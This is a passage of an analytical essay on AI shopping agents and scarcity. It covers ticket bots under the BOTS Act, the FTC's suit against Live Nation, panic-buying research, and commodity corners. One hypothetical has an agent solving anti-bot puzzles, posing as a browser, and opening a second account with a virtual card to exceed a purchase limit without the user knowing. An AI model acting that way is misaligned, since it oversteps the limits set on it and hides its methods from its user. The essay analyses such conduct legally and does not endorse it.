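A person might tell an agent to buy four seats the moment they go on sale, where the limit is six. If the agent uses the person's own account and card, the purchase is probably lawful even if it beats most human buyers, because neither speed nor automation is an offence in itself. The risk comes from the rules on purchase order. An agent that solves a puzzle meant to keep software out of the queue, or disguises itself as an ordinary browser to get past a block, looks like it is circumventing a technical control, even if it buys only one ticket. Entering a code that the site texted to the user's own phone, with the user's permission, does not look like circumvention. If a site prohibits agents only in its terms, the buyer may breach a contract by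 using one, but the prohibition is hard to call a technical control.

Now suppose the person asks for ten seats. The agent reaches the limit of six, then opens a second account with a new email address and a virtual card and buys four more. Key Investment Group allegedly did the same thing on a larger scale. The first prohibition applies even if the buyer doesn't resell the tickets, so a parent buying for a family reunion would break it too, although the FTC has shown no interest in such people. If the user typed "get me ten together" and never learned how the agent did it, it isn't obvious that anyone had the knowledge required for a fine. Whether the user or the agent's maker should be liable is part of a wider problem that comes up again with retailers' defenses.

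In the third case, 10,000 fans each send an agent to the same sale, using a real account and staying within the purchase limit. They may buy every ticket, as the 1,000 buyers with agents did in the earlier example, but nobody has circumvented anything, so the Act does not apply.

Telling many households' agents apart from a broker's operation could be difficult. Some of Elite's pullers were real people who bought in their own names, and the FTC treated their accounts as the broker's because the broker controlled them. Judge Russell also wrote that people working in concert could do the same harm as bots. The relevant difference is who gives the instructions and who ends up with the tickets, but a website can't detect either. It can detect IP addresses, and agents that all run in one company's cloud may share a few of them. A check built to catch one broker behind many accounts could therefore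 block thousands of honest households while missing a broker who pays for proxies.

The third case, a shortage in which everyone's software follows the rules, matters most for essential goods because a law against cheating does not address it.

### The case against Live Nation

Enforcing purchase limits costs a seller money, and Ticketmaster had a further financial incentive to enforce them weakly. It runs a resale marketplace, so it can collect a fee on the first sale and another when a broker resells the same seat. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and Live Nation, alleging that they publicly claimed to impose strict limits while letting brokers exceed them.

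The FTC quotes an internal email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". It alleges that they offered brokers a program called TradeDesk, which shows tickets from many accounts on one screen for resale, and that in 2021 they rejected outside identity checks as "too effective". The 2018 slide listed five brokers with 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets, and estimated that keeping their tickets off the resale site would cost $7.7 million in sales and just under $1 million in operating income. It also warned of a "serious negative economic impact" if the company enforced an eight-ticket limit across the board.

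Most of this suit under the BOTS Act concerns the second prohibition, which bars selling tickets that the seller knew or should have known were obtained illegally. In a January motion, Live Nation (2026) replied that Ticketmaster only provides a platform and does not sell the tickets that others list there. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and both sides must now exchange evidence (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

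Live Nation gave its formal answer in October, which Houghton (2026) summarized in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*. The company wrote that the FTC was trying to "flip the Act on its head" by punishing the ticket issuers the Act was meant to protect. It said it had spent more than $1 billion fighting scalpers since 2010 and had blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. The number of blocked attempts suggests heavy bot traffic but has little bearing on whether the company let known brokers through.

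Its better argument is that ticket companies may drop purchase limits if setting them brings lawsuits. A seller that sets no limits has nothing for a broker to circumvent, so it can't be liable under the Act. That is a fair reading of the text, but a company could instead keep its limits and stop reselling tickets from accounts it knows belong to one broker, though it would lose some fees. A court that accepted the FTC's theory would be asking for roughly that.

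The FTC's two positions are in slight tension. It has to show that the broker Key Investment Group circumvented Ticketmaster's controls, while arguing in its case against Live Nation that Ticketmaster tolerated this. Both can be true if the software was meant to stop brokers and managers preferred not to look at who got past it.

The ticket evidence probably overstates how readily a grocer that does not host resale would tolerate resellers, because it earns no second fee and the angry parents are its own customers. The evidence applies much better to big online marketplaces, where the same company may sell formula itself and also take a commission from a third party reselling it at twice the price.

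### Does resale help or harm fans?

The usual defense of resale is that it moves tickets to the people who will pay most. Brokers also argue that it spares fans the scramble on the morning of the sale and sometimes leaves bargains when a show sells poorly. The broker takes a risk too, since an unsold ticket is worthless after the concert.

Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, disagrees with nearly all of this. Shearer estimates that Americans lose $4.9 billion a year on tickets resold above face value and gain only $414 million on those that brokers sell below it. (The rest of the $11 billion in the title is mostly excessive service fees.) Brokers reallocate tickets to richer fans, who aren't necessarily more eager to go. High prices normally encourage producers to make more, but here the broker collects the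 extra money instead of the artist, so it doesn't lead artists to add shows. Shearer proposes banning resale above face value and making platforms liable as well as brokers.

The $4.9 billion needs some care. It is money that moves from fans to resellers, and treating all of it as a loss assumes that the fans who paid would otherwise have got the same seats at face value. Many would have got nothing. In the running example of 3,000 people, 1,000 units at $20 and a resale price of $35, compare a world without resellers, where everyone has a one-in-three chance, with one where resellers take the lot:

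- Someone who would pay up to $50 expects to gain a third of $30, or $10, without resellers. With them, the person buys for certain at $35 and gains $15.
- Someone who would pay up to $30 expects to gain a third of $10, or about $3, without resellers, and gets nothing with them.

The break-even point is $42.50. Fewer than a third of buyers value the item that highly, and the rest are worse off. Shearer's total therefore exaggerates the harm to fans who pay resale prices and leaves out fans who gave up because of those prices. I have seen no estimate that includes both.

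The arithmetic also helps explain why people disagree so much about scalpers, who may leave a devoted fan with money better off but usually not a student.

Of the arguments in the dispute, Shearer's point about supply applies best to essential goods. If a reseller doubles the price of a tub of formula, the factory receives none of the increase, so it has no more reason to increase production. The defense that brokers take on risk applies poorly, because formula that households urgently need is easy to resell. The reseller therefore bears little risk and takes none off the shop.

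## Pandemic panic buying and automatic reordering

Even without resellers, households can empty a shop's shelves by panic buying, which means buying earlier or in larger amounts than usual because they expect a shortage. *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Keane and Neal, 2020) describes how the talk-show host Johnny Carson joked on American television in 1973 about a shortage of toilet paper, and people then bought so much that they caused a real one. Most of the evidence on panic buying concerns food and household supplies, so it applies more directly to essential goods than the evidence on scalping does, but the buyers were people rather than software.

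### When early buying empties the shelf

Suppose a shop's customers normally buy D units of a product each week. One week, a share p of them also buy k extra weeks' worth. Demand that week is then D(1 + pk). If the shop has stock for 1.5 weeks and no delivery is due, it runs out before the week ends if pk exceeds 0.5.

Suppose 1,000 households each normally buy one pack a week, and the shop has 1,500 packs. If 30% of the households buy two extra weeks' worth, those 300 take 900 packs. The other 700 want one each, which brings total demand to 1,600 packs. The last 100 households get none, even though no household has bought more than three packs or used more than usual.

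The more stock a shop holds, the more households have to buy early to empty the shelf. The table gives the share of households above which this happens.

| Stock on hand | Each buys 1 extra week | Each buys 2 extra weeks | Each buys 4 extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 weeks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 weeks | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 weeks | cannot happen | 100% | 50% |

A burst like this can end on its own. The next week the 300 early buyers still have packs at home, so demand falls to about 700 and an ordinary delivery of 1,000 covers it. But 100 households have now seen an empty shelf and may have sent a photo of it to their friends, which could prompt more early buying.

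Whether a household should buy early depends on what it expects others to do. Suppose that storing two extra packs costs it $2 in space and inconvenience, and running out would do $40 of harm. Buying early is then worthwhile if the chance of finding the shelf empty is above 5%. A household that expects everyone else to shop normally should do the same, because 1,500 packs are plenty. If it expects everyone to buy two extra weeks' worth, it should buy now, because demand will be 3,000 packs and only 1,500 are available. Either expectation comes true if enough people hold it. Since this can happen without anyone acting irrationally, the word "panic" is slightly misleading.

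Shortages of essential goods start more easily because running out does more harm. With the same $2 storage cost, a parent who puts the harm of running out of formula at $1,000 should buy early once the chance of an empty shelf reaches 0.2%. Shelf life and available cash limit how much people can buy early, since few can store a month of fresh milk.

### Who bought more in March 2020

British newspapers blamed the empty shelves of March 2020 on a few greedy shoppers. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2020) checks this claim using the records of 17,093 households that scan the barcode of every grocery item they bring home. It compares the four weeks before the national lockdown of March 23 with the same weeks of 2019.

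Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and canned food peaked on March 14, at more than 80% above its January and February average, and was close to normal again when the lockdown began. Spending on household supplies peaked the same day, at more than 70% above its average. The quantity bought rose by more than a quarter over the four weeks in 30 of 138 product categories. Soap more than doubled, soup rose 75%, cold treatments 64% and dried pasta 49%. Painkillers were also among the 30.

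The average rise across those 30 categories was 44%. O'Connell and colleagues found that, on average, 70% of the rise came from households buying the product more often and the rest from buying more each time. In most categories the amount per purchase rose by only 5–15%. This is roughly as if 100 purchases of one pack became 131 purchases of 1.1 packs.

They found that about three-quarters of the increase in frequency came from additional households buying the product during the four weeks, rather than the same households buying it more often. Extra shopping trips explained little of the increase. People mostly made their usual trips but were more likely to buy pasta or soap. In terms of the condition above, p was large and k was small.

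The 44% rise is also hard to attribute to a few greedy households. If 1% of households had caused all of it, each would have had to buy about 176 weeks' worth of the product in a month. A few people did buy on that scale (the *Daily Mail* found one with 400 tins and 700 nappies), but not 1% of the country. Households that bought a lot more of one product were only slightly more likely to buy a lot more of another (the median correlation was 0.1), so there was little sign of a distinct group of hoarders.

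If demand rises 44% and deliveries continue at their normal rate, a shop with half a week of spare stock runs out in the second week. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs per purchase would have cut the average rise only from 44% to 34%, even if no household had got around it by switching products or making more trips.

The scanner data record only what people bought, so they leave out shoppers who wanted flour and found none. The true rise in demand was probably larger, which, if anything, strengthens the finding that many people took part. People stockpiling for resale are also unlikely to volunteer for a scanning panel, so the data could miss some resellers, though there would have to be many of them to change the results much. Some of the extra soap was also for washing hands rather than for stockpiling.

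Panic buying also favored wealthier households. Households in the top occupational group increased their purchases in the 30 categories by 55%, compared with 30% in the bottom group, and nearly all of the difference came from how often they bought. A family that spends its whole grocery budget every week can't easily bring next week's shopping forward. Early buying can therefore shift goods away from poorer households and toward richer ones even when prices stay the same.

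### Lockdowns, news and online searches

Keane and Neal used a much rougher measure to cover many more countries. They built a daily index of consumer panic for 54 countries from Google searches for terms such as "toilet paper", "panic buying" and "hoarding", from January to April 2020. The index doesn't record who bought what, and some people search for toilet paper because the shop has already run out. But its timing fits the sales figures. In Europe and North America the average index rose from a normal level of about 0.4 to 2.8 on March 11. Spending on paper products in the week to March 15 was 50% higher than a year before in Italy, 134% higher in Britain and 217% higher in the United States.

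In their model, the main trigger of panic was the announcement of limits on movement within a country. Panic rose sharply after these announcements and mostly subsided within a week to ten days. Governments that announced limits earlier than others caused more panic. Bans on travelers from abroad had no detectable effect. Restrictions announced in other countries also raised panic, so people in many places were reacting to the same news at once, before anything had changed in their own shops.

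News of a shortage may not be enough by itself to make people stockpile. Dolan (2026), in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online*, describes a two-part study by Loreta Axhami of the University of Tirana and colleagues. In an online experiment, 183 adults in Italy read an invented article about eggs. Those who read of a shortage planned to buy 11.6 eggs on their next trip, and those who read that eggs were plentiful planned to buy 9.2. The researchers also studied five years of loyalty-card records from 500 shoppers at an Albanian supermarket chain. Shoppers bought more when the press covered shortages, but only in months when people were also searching online for information about scarcity. This is a correlation in monthly data from one chain, and worried people may simply search more and buy more. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about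 predicting purchases from what people say they will do after one headline.

A scare can lead people to stock up on goods whose supply it doesn't affect, and enough of these buyers can cause a shortage. In November 2026, after a string of technology outages in the United States, the investment firm Mizuho Securities reported panic buying of generators and other emergency items at Costco, according to CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026). Walmart said its customers were stocking up on propane, bottled water and camping gear after a Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*).

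### Slow shop prices: rice in 2008

Some people buy early because they expect the price to go up. Shops are often slow to pass on higher costs, so the old price is in effect a temporary discount. *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (Hansman, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied this with sales records from 10,561 US food stores during the 2008 rice crisis.

India banned rice exports in October 2007, and the world price rose by roughly 300%, peaking in April and May 2008. Prices in American stores barely moved at first. Between April 19 and May 10, the average store sold more than 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks. Effectively all the extra buying took place before stores raised their prices. Half the stores then raised them substantially within a few weeks, and the April price was 22% below the level where the average settled.

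Most people who hoarded rice wanted it for themselves. Hong, de Paula and Singh found in *Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles* that households that had bought rice before, especially those of Asian ethnicity, nearly doubled their purchases around the peak, and that even households with no motive to resell hoarded rice.

Shoppers' good timing could be a coincidence, so Hansman and colleagues also compared products. Purchases more than doubled for the 25% of products whose prices later rose most, and hardly changed for the 25% whose prices rose least. The price increases remained at the end of 2009, long after the rush was over, which suggests that the rush did not cause them. Some shoppers seem to have known which products were about to get more expensive.

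To separate this motive from plain caution, the paper uses a model of a household deciding how much to store. The best amount is

I = (m + γbσ²) / (c + γσ²)

Here m is the price rise the household expects, b is the amount it will need in the next period, σ² measures how uncertain the future price is, γ measures how much the household dislikes risk, and c is the cost of storage. The term m represents speculation, or buying because the price will probably rise, while γbσ² represents precaution, or buying because the price might rise and the household will need the goods anyway. With no uncertainty, the formula becomes I = m/c.

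A supermarket promotion is close to that simple case, because shoppers know what the price will be afterwards. Hansman and colleagues found that when a price was about to go up by 10% at the end of a promotion, people bought about 12% more. From this they calculated the price rises shoppers would have been expecting in April 2008 if they were buying only to speculate. A product with sales up 60% implies an expected rise of 50%, and one with sales up 12% implies 10%. If shoppers were only speculating and predicted prices correctly, the first product's price should later have risen by 40 percentage points more than the second's. The actual difference was about a tenth of that. The estimated slope between implied and actual price rises was 0.1 to 0.15, where 1 would mean pure speculation and 0 pure precaution. For rice in March 2020, the slope was about 0.01.

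The 2023 version of *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* concludes that speculation mattered but precaution mattered more. It treats the slope as a lower bound because errors in the data flatten it. Earlier versions reached different conclusions. One from April 2020 attributed roughly half of the 2008 hoarding to slow price adjustment, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Retailers Inadvertently Contribute to Hoarding* (2020), and the abstract of another rejected panic and precaution altogether. The 2023 result is the better one to use, but it deserves some caution because the conclusion has changed so much on the same rice data.

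The model assumes households can always buy rice later at some price, so it has no separate term for the fear of finding none. The test groups that fear with precaution. The result therefore fits the empty-shelf explanation quite well but does not test it directly.

Slow price adjustment matters most for goods that store well, such as rice, canned food and painkillers. Fuel is an in-between case because drivers have limited room to store it. If cars use half a tank a week and drivers start refilling at half full instead of a quarter full, about 0.4 weeks of demand moves forward almost at once, which would use up most of a half-week reserve. American drivers similarly topped up so often in the 1970s that they made the queues worse. If a shop or filling station can't raise its price at all, the implied discount on buying now lasts longer, which is one of the arguments over price-gouging laws.

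### What automatic reordering might change

None of these studies observed software doing the buying, so the rest of this discussion is inference from them.

Automatic purchasing tools already exist. Amazon's Auto-Buy purchases a product once its price falls to a level the customer has set, and Amazon's assistant can reorder household staples, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Google has a similar checkout feature, and the grocery research group IGD expects the delivery company Instacart's agents to automate replenishment eventually. But Walmart (2025) found that 46% of shoppers said they were unlikely to let a digital assistant handle a whole shopping trip, though shoppers were more comfortable using one for household essentials than for furniture or food.

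Automatic reordering could reduce panic buying, because a fixed subscription keeps a household's k at zero even in a panic. In the example of the shop with 1,500 packs, 30% of households buy two extra weeks' worth. If a sixth of all households bought only on fixed schedules, and those who would have panicked were as likely as anyone else to be among them, pk would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the stock would just meet demand. Agents could help more by keeping a steady reserve at home. If every household built up two weeks' supply over 20 weeks, normal demand would rise by only 10% during that time, and households with a reserve would have less reason to panic buy.

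This works only if people rely on the software for their purchases. Someone with a monthly delivery of toilet paper can still see an alarming photo and drive to the shop for more, and then the subscription adds to demand instead of replacing a panic purchase.

In the pessimistic case, a household gives its agent an instruction like "make sure we never run out", and the agent buys more whenever it detects signs of a shortage. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 households have agents that buy two extra packs whenever the shop's page shows fewer than 600 left. In an ordinary week, the stock falls below 600 after about 900 packs have sold. The 300 agents then order 600 packs and clear the shelf, leaving nearly 100 households unable to buy any. The shortage occurs without a rumor or a fall in supply because many agents share the same badly chosen threshold.

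People also have thresholds, but these vary from person to person, and people may be at work or asleep when the number changes. The British rush built up over about two weeks, which gave supermarkets time to send more lorries. A 44% rise over four weeks adds 1.76 weeks of normal demand. If software placed all those extra orders in one afternoon, on top of a normal week's demand, the shop would have 1.5 weeks of stock to meet 2.76 weeks of demand. A headline could also trigger many orders at once. In the Albanian data, news coverage mattered only when people also looked for information. An AI shopper that checks the news before every order would look for information on behalf of all its users, including those who would not have done so themselves.

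Software may also be better at detecting slow price rises. Public world prices for rice rose for months before American households reacted in April 2008. Agents that followed those prices could have bought earlier and picked the right products. Buying spread over months would strain shops less than a three-week rush, but a thousand agents reacting to the same price on the same morning would strain them more. Home delivery also makes stocking up easier. In the formula without uncertainty, halving the storage cost c doubles the amount a household stores for any expected price rise.

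Shops' reordering can then magnify the swing. A shop's software might forecast that next week's sales will match last week's, and order enough to start the week with 1.5 weeks of stock. Normally it orders 1,000 packs. After the panic week, in which the shop sold all 1,500 packs in stock, it orders 2,250. Demand then drops to 700, and the next order is zero. Swings in orders grow as they pass from shops up the supply chain to producers, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Real ordering systems smooth their forecasts more than this, but a manufacturer that receives orders of 1,000, 2,250 and 0 will still struggle to tell a scare from a lasting change in demand.

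Household agents are still too rare to do much good or harm. At the Black Friday share reported earlier, about one order in 6,150, pk would reach only 0.0016 even if every agent bought ten extra weeks' worth. If each agent bought two extra weeks' worth and stores held 1.5 weeks of stock, agents would need to shop for more than a quarter of households to empty the shelf on their own. A smaller share could matter if people were already buying early and the shelf was close to empty.

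### The data that would decide it

Researchers would need order logs from the weeks around a real scare, such as a hurricane warning or an infant formula recall. The logs should record whether a person or software placed each order, the rule that triggered any automatic order, the exact time, and how the quantity compares with what that household usually buys. Retailers such as Amazon and Walmart probably hold most of this data.

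Three comparisons would largely show how automatic reordering affects panic buying. If households with agents bought fewer extra weeks of supplies than similar households without them, the software steadies demand. If agents' orders were concentrated in the same few minutes, the agents share a trigger, regardless of how much they ordered in total. A household's other purchases would show whether its automatic orders replaced shopping trips or added to them.

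People who set up automatic reorders are probably more organized than average and may keep fuller cupboards anyway, so comparing them with other shoppers could make the software look more helpful than it is. A better comparison would be possible if a retailer introduced the feature in some regions before others and a scare hit both before the rollout was complete. Simulated shortages can show how an AI agent orders when given a particular instruction, but not which instructions frightened people would give it or how many would switch it off and shop in person.

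## Corners and squeezes in commodity markets

Unlike people who buy early in a panic, a trader who corners a market gains when others go without. A corner is control of most of the available supply of a good, and a squeeze forces those who must buy or deliver it to pay the holder's price. The best evidence comes from commodity exchanges, where regulators and courts have reconstructed some episodes almost trade by trade. The buyers in these episodes were wealthy people and firms rather than software.

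### How a corner works

A futures contract is a promise to deliver a fixed amount of a good on a set date at a set price. Mining companies and farmers sell these contracts to fix their price in advance, which is called hedging, and speculators sell them hoping to buy the goods more cheaply later. Sellers who owe delivery are called short, and buyers are called long. Most traders cancel out their contracts before the delivery date by taking opposite ones, so outstanding contracts can cover far more goods than the exchange's warehouses hold.

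Suppose those warehouses hold 100 tonnes of a metal that trades at $1,000 a tonne.

1. A buyer pays $60,000 for 60 tonnes and leaves them in storage.
2. The same buyer takes long contracts for 80 tonnes at $1,000, due at the end of the month. The exchange asks only for a deposit at this stage.
3. The date approaches, and the buyer neither sells metal nor cancels contracts. The shorts owe 80 tonnes, but other people own only 40.
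4. The shorts scramble for those 40 tonnes and deliver them, and the buyer pays the agreed $40,000.
5. For the last 40 tonnes, the shorts have nobody else to turn to. The buyer charges $1,800 a tonne to let them out of contracts made at $1,000, and collects $32,000.

The buyer now owns all 100 tonnes, which cost $100,000, and has to sell them in a market without short sellers desperate to buy. At an average of $900 a tonne, the buyer loses $10,000 on the metal but ends up $22,000 ahead overall. The scheme loses money if the average price is below $680 a tonne.

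The $1,800 also depends on the shorts having no alternative. If they could bring in acceptable metal from another city in time for an extra $300 a tonne, nobody would pay more than $1,300.

In December 1947, Great Western Food Distributors built up a dominant position in Chicago egg futures while buying refrigerated eggs. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Great Western Food Distributors, Inc. v. Brannan* (7th Cir. 1953), by December 22 the company held 51% of the deliverable eggs in the city, or about 13 million eggs. Of the 230 short contracts still open, 113 could be settled only by dealing with Great Western. The December futures price ended nearly 6 cents a dozen above the January price, compared with a usual gap of about 2 cents.

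Eggs were plentiful elsewhere, but delivering them in Chicago cost about 1.75 cents a dozen more, and after 9:00 a.m. on December 22 the exchange no longer accepted them. The judges therefore held that controlling the local supply was enough for a corner. They rejected for lack of evidence the government's claim that egg prices were too high overall, but upheld a one-year trading ban.

### The Hunt brothers' silver, 1979–80

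Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert Hunt began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it underpriced. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that by the end of 1979 the brothers and a Bermuda company they had set up with two Saudi investors controlled about 195 million ounces, half of it through futures. The price rose from below $10 in July to $34.45 on December 31, and passed $50 on January 17, 1980.

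This was about 15% of the world's estimated silver, far short of a corner. But Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, testified for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that the Hunts and a second set of traders, the Conti group, owned more than half of the deliverable silver in the warehouses of New York's Commodity Exchange (COMEX). They also held March contracts for 122% of all the silver in those warehouses. Herbert Hunt had told the exchange in November that he was not working with the Conti group, according to the chronology *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*.

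The rising price hurt shorts even when they had the metal. The trading firm Phibro owned a large silver inventory and had sold about 12,000 contracts to hedge it. As the price rose, the inventory gained value on paper, but the exchange required Phibro to cover its losses on the contracts in cash every day (these payments are called margin). Phibro feared it would owe another $3 billion, so in January it sold the Hunts 28.5 million ounces for about $36 an ounce, well below the market price. In the same deal, the Hunts gave Phibro about 5,700 of their long contracts, which cancelled nearly half of its short ones.

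The Hunts received these daily payments. Each $1 rise in the price brought them about $97 million in cash, which they could withdraw, and each $1 fall would cost them the same amount.

The exchanges then changed the rules. COMEX limited the size of positions on January 7, and on January 21 it allowed traders only to close existing positions. The Chicago Board of Trade, the other big silver exchange, did much the same the next day. With no new buyers allowed, silver fell by about $10 on January 22. By then, high prices had also hurt the Hunts by leading industrial users to cut back and owners of silver to sell it.

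The price held above $30 until early March, then collapsed to $10.80 on March 27. The Hunts had borrowed heavily to keep up their payments, and they stopped paying their brokers that week. They also missed a $434 million installment to Phibro. Their silver debts came to about $1.75 billion, and officials feared that some of Wall Street's largest brokers would fail. A $1.1 billion loan, arranged through the family's oil company, let them repay the brokers.

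The Hunts complained that exchange governors who held short positions had changed the rules to save their own money. A CFTC review found no proof of a conflict of interest. The complaint is not absurd, though, because COMEX also cut the deposit it required on silver by a third on March 26, after one of the Hunts' brokers had asked for relief.

In 1988 a jury found the Hunt brothers liable for manipulation, monopolization and fraud against Minpeco, a Peruvian minerals trader that had held short positions, and the judgment exceeded $132 million. The next year Bunker Hunt settled the CFTC's charges with a $10 million penalty and a trading ban, as the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989) reported. The two brothers lost more than $1 billion.

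### Nickel in London, 2022

In the nickel squeeze, by contrast, the largest positions were short. Several firms had sold nickel forward long before March 2022, ostensibly to hedge, according to investingLive's *LME publishes independent review of the 2022 nickel market fiasco* (2023). One was Tsingshan, the world's largest nickel producer. Consultants hired by the London Metal Exchange (LME) found four large short holders and one financial firm on the other side, Home (2023) reported.

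Much of the short position was in private contracts with banks and brokers, which the exchange could not see. A bank that buys nickel forward from a producer usually sells the same amount on the exchange to protect itself. If the producer stops paying margin as the price rises, the bank still has its short position on the exchange and may have to buy nickel at almost any price to close it, which raises the price for everyone else who is short. According to the LME, clients had left over $1 billion of these private margin calls unpaid before March 8.

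Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already raised metal prices. According to the *Final Notice* (2025) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the London Metal Exchange, the exchange's main nickel contract opened on March 7, 2022 at just under $30,000 a tonne and closed at $50,300. Managers worried about low warehouse stocks and possible defaults. That evening they limited how far the price for immediate delivery could rise above later prices and let traders with short positions postpone delivery, but they did not cap the price of the main contract.

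Staff in Hong Kong were in charge overnight. The exchange had price bands, automatic limits that reject orders too far from recent prices, but the staff had learned to treat them as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms. Traders kept calling to say their high bids were genuine. At 4:49 a.m. London time, with nickel at $60,000, the staff switched the bands off. By 6:08 the price was $101,365, up 44% in 24 minutes.

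The LME suspended trading at 8:15 and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, about $12 billion worth. At $80,000 a tonne, its members would have owed nearly $20 billion in margin at 9:00, and several would probably have defaulted. Trading resumed on March 16. The cancellation also took profits from people who had sold at the highest prices. Two investment funds run by Elliott claimed $456 million, but the High Court rejected their claim in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). They also lost on appeal, as Mining Weekly reported in *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

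None of these documents establishes that anyone had cornered nickel. The short sellers' own rush to buy squeezed them, and the FCA called the interaction between private contracts and the exchange the largest driver of the price swings. The LME has since introduced daily price limits of 15% and weekly reports of private positions. In 2021, it had considered requiring more reporting but dropped the idea after traders objected that it would duplicate other rules.

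### Rice in 2007–08, a spike without a corner

A price can triple without anyone controlling the supply. The benchmark Thai rice price rose from $335 a tonne in October 2007 to over $1,000 in April 2008, according to Dawe and Slayton, who studied the crisis for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). American shoppers rushed to buy rice that spring, but on a much smaller scale than governments did.

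Global rice prices surged in 2007–08 without a crop failure. The US Department of Agriculture's *What's Behind the Surge in Global Rice Prices?* explains that Vietnam and India, the second- and third-largest exporters, restricted new sales in fall 2007, China taxed exports in December, and India and Vietnam reimposed their bans in March. Like traders cornering a market, these governments withheld supply, but they did so to keep rice cheap at home rather than to sell it abroad at a higher price.

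Importers made things worse by buying in a hurry. A chart in Slayton's *Rice Crisis Forensics* shows a Philippine government tender at more than $700 a tonne and a later one at more than $1,100. According to Poapongsakorn, Thailand, the largest exporter, imposed no restrictions and shipped record amounts, more than 0.9 million tons a month. The price of rice tripled despite these shipments, which looks more like panic buying than hoarding by exporters.

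The end of the spike also fits this account. Japan had about 1.5 million tons of rice in warehouses that it could not re-export without American consent. In mid-May 2008 the two governments agreed that Japan could sell it to the Philippines, and the announcement was enough to start the price falling, according to KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011). A promise of rice would reassure buyers who were afraid of running out, though it would do little for people who had already run out.

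People still disagree about how much financial speculators contributed to the rise in food prices. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute argued that speculation in commodity futures, along with panic and export controls, had pushed prices much higher. The usual objection is that futures traders don't handle the rice itself, so they can raise today's price only if someone responds by storing more rice, and the extra stocks should be visible.

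The economist Peter Timmer, who helped broker the Japanese deal, pointed out that hundreds of millions of farmers, millions of traders and billions of consumers handle rice, and that it keeps for more than a year. By his account, if higher futures prices lead each of them to hold a little more, total stocks can change a lot without anyone measuring it.

BSI Economics, by contrast, argued that the rice futures market was too narrow to have had much effect, and blamed governments. FAO also concluded that government policies drove the surge. The evidence against governments is stronger because the dates of their decisions match the price movements, whereas nobody has counted the household and farm stocks that Timmer's explanation depends on. But the two explanations are reasonably compatible, since export bans would have given households and farmers a good reason to keep their rice. Domestic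 rice prices in developing countries rose by up to 90% in a year, and poor households there get more than a quarter of their calories from rice.

### Position limits and manipulation law

Regulators try to prevent corners by capping how much one trader may hold. After the silver crisis, the CFTC required exchanges to set such position limits for every commodity that lacked a federal one. According to Berkovitz, the main rule in 2010 barred any speculator from holding more than a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply in the month when a contract fell due. For contracts due in later months, exchanges could instead question any trader whose position passed a set level and order the trader to stop adding to it. COMEX's first overall limit for silver was 2,000 contracts, a tenth of what the Hunts had held across the two exchanges.

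A position limit restricts speculators much as a purchase limit restricts shoppers, and both fail when one party looks like many. Ticket brokers got around purchase limits by using thousands of accounts. Short sellers of nickel spread their positions across several brokers and private contracts, which hid the overall risk, according to consultants cited in City A.M.'s *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*.

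The law can also punish a corner afterwards, but only if it was deliberate. The Seventh Circuit wrote that corners can develop unintentionally and that traders who end up with one by accident should keep their right to trade. Great Western lost partly because one of its officers had told an investigator that he hoped to widen the gap between December and January prices.

### What it would take to corner a household good

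Ordinary scalpers need a price that is already too low, but a cornerer can create the shortage. In the earlier example of an essential good priced at $20, a 10% cut in supply raised the market-clearing price to about $57. Suppose there is no shortage of that good, and 1,000 units are on sale for 1,000 households. A reseller who buys them all for $20,000 and throws 100 away could sell the other 900 for about $51,600.

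That calculation assumes no more stock arrives. When a shop sells out in an hour, it orders more, and if another 1,000 units come two days later, the reseller needs another $20,000 to buy them. By then many households will have what they need for the week. The reseller also needs somewhere to keep the goods and, if the shop limits each customer to two units, 500 accounts for each delivery.

Shops in neighboring towns limit what a reseller can charge, as out-of-town eggs did in Chicago. If the next town has plenty at $20 and the trip costs a household $10, no one will pay the reseller more than $30, and the most the reseller could make falls from about $31,600 to about $8,800. If one driver buys for three households, that limit drops to about $23.

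Capital is therefore a smaller obstacle in local markets. The Hunts needed billions for silver, but $20,000 would buy a week's supply of infant formula in a small town. Fast resupply protects the town, but it can fail when a storm closes the roads, an island gets only one ship a week, or a single factory makes most of a medicine. Prescription rules would not stop a licensed wholesaler from buying up a scarce drug.

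Tickets can't be resupplied, yet REPS, which held a large share of the Pitbull seats, allegedly made only about $22 on each. Fans can stay home if the price is too high, but a short seller with a delivery date has to buy, and so does a family with a hungry baby, although the family can pay only what it has.

Perishable goods are easier to corner because stocks are small late in the season and nobody can add to them before the next harvest, but they are harder to profit from because the holder must sell before they rot. In fall 1955 the onion grower Vincent Kosuga and the produce distributor Sam Siegel bought 928 carloads of onions, 98% of the stock available in Chicago, according to charges that Time reported. They made growers buy some of the onions by threatening to dump them all, then sold futures and let the price collapse, according to Financial History (2021). By March 1956 a 50-pound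 bag of onions cost as little as 10 cents, half the price of an empty bag. Congress banned onion futures in 1958.

### Could separate agents do it without a plan?

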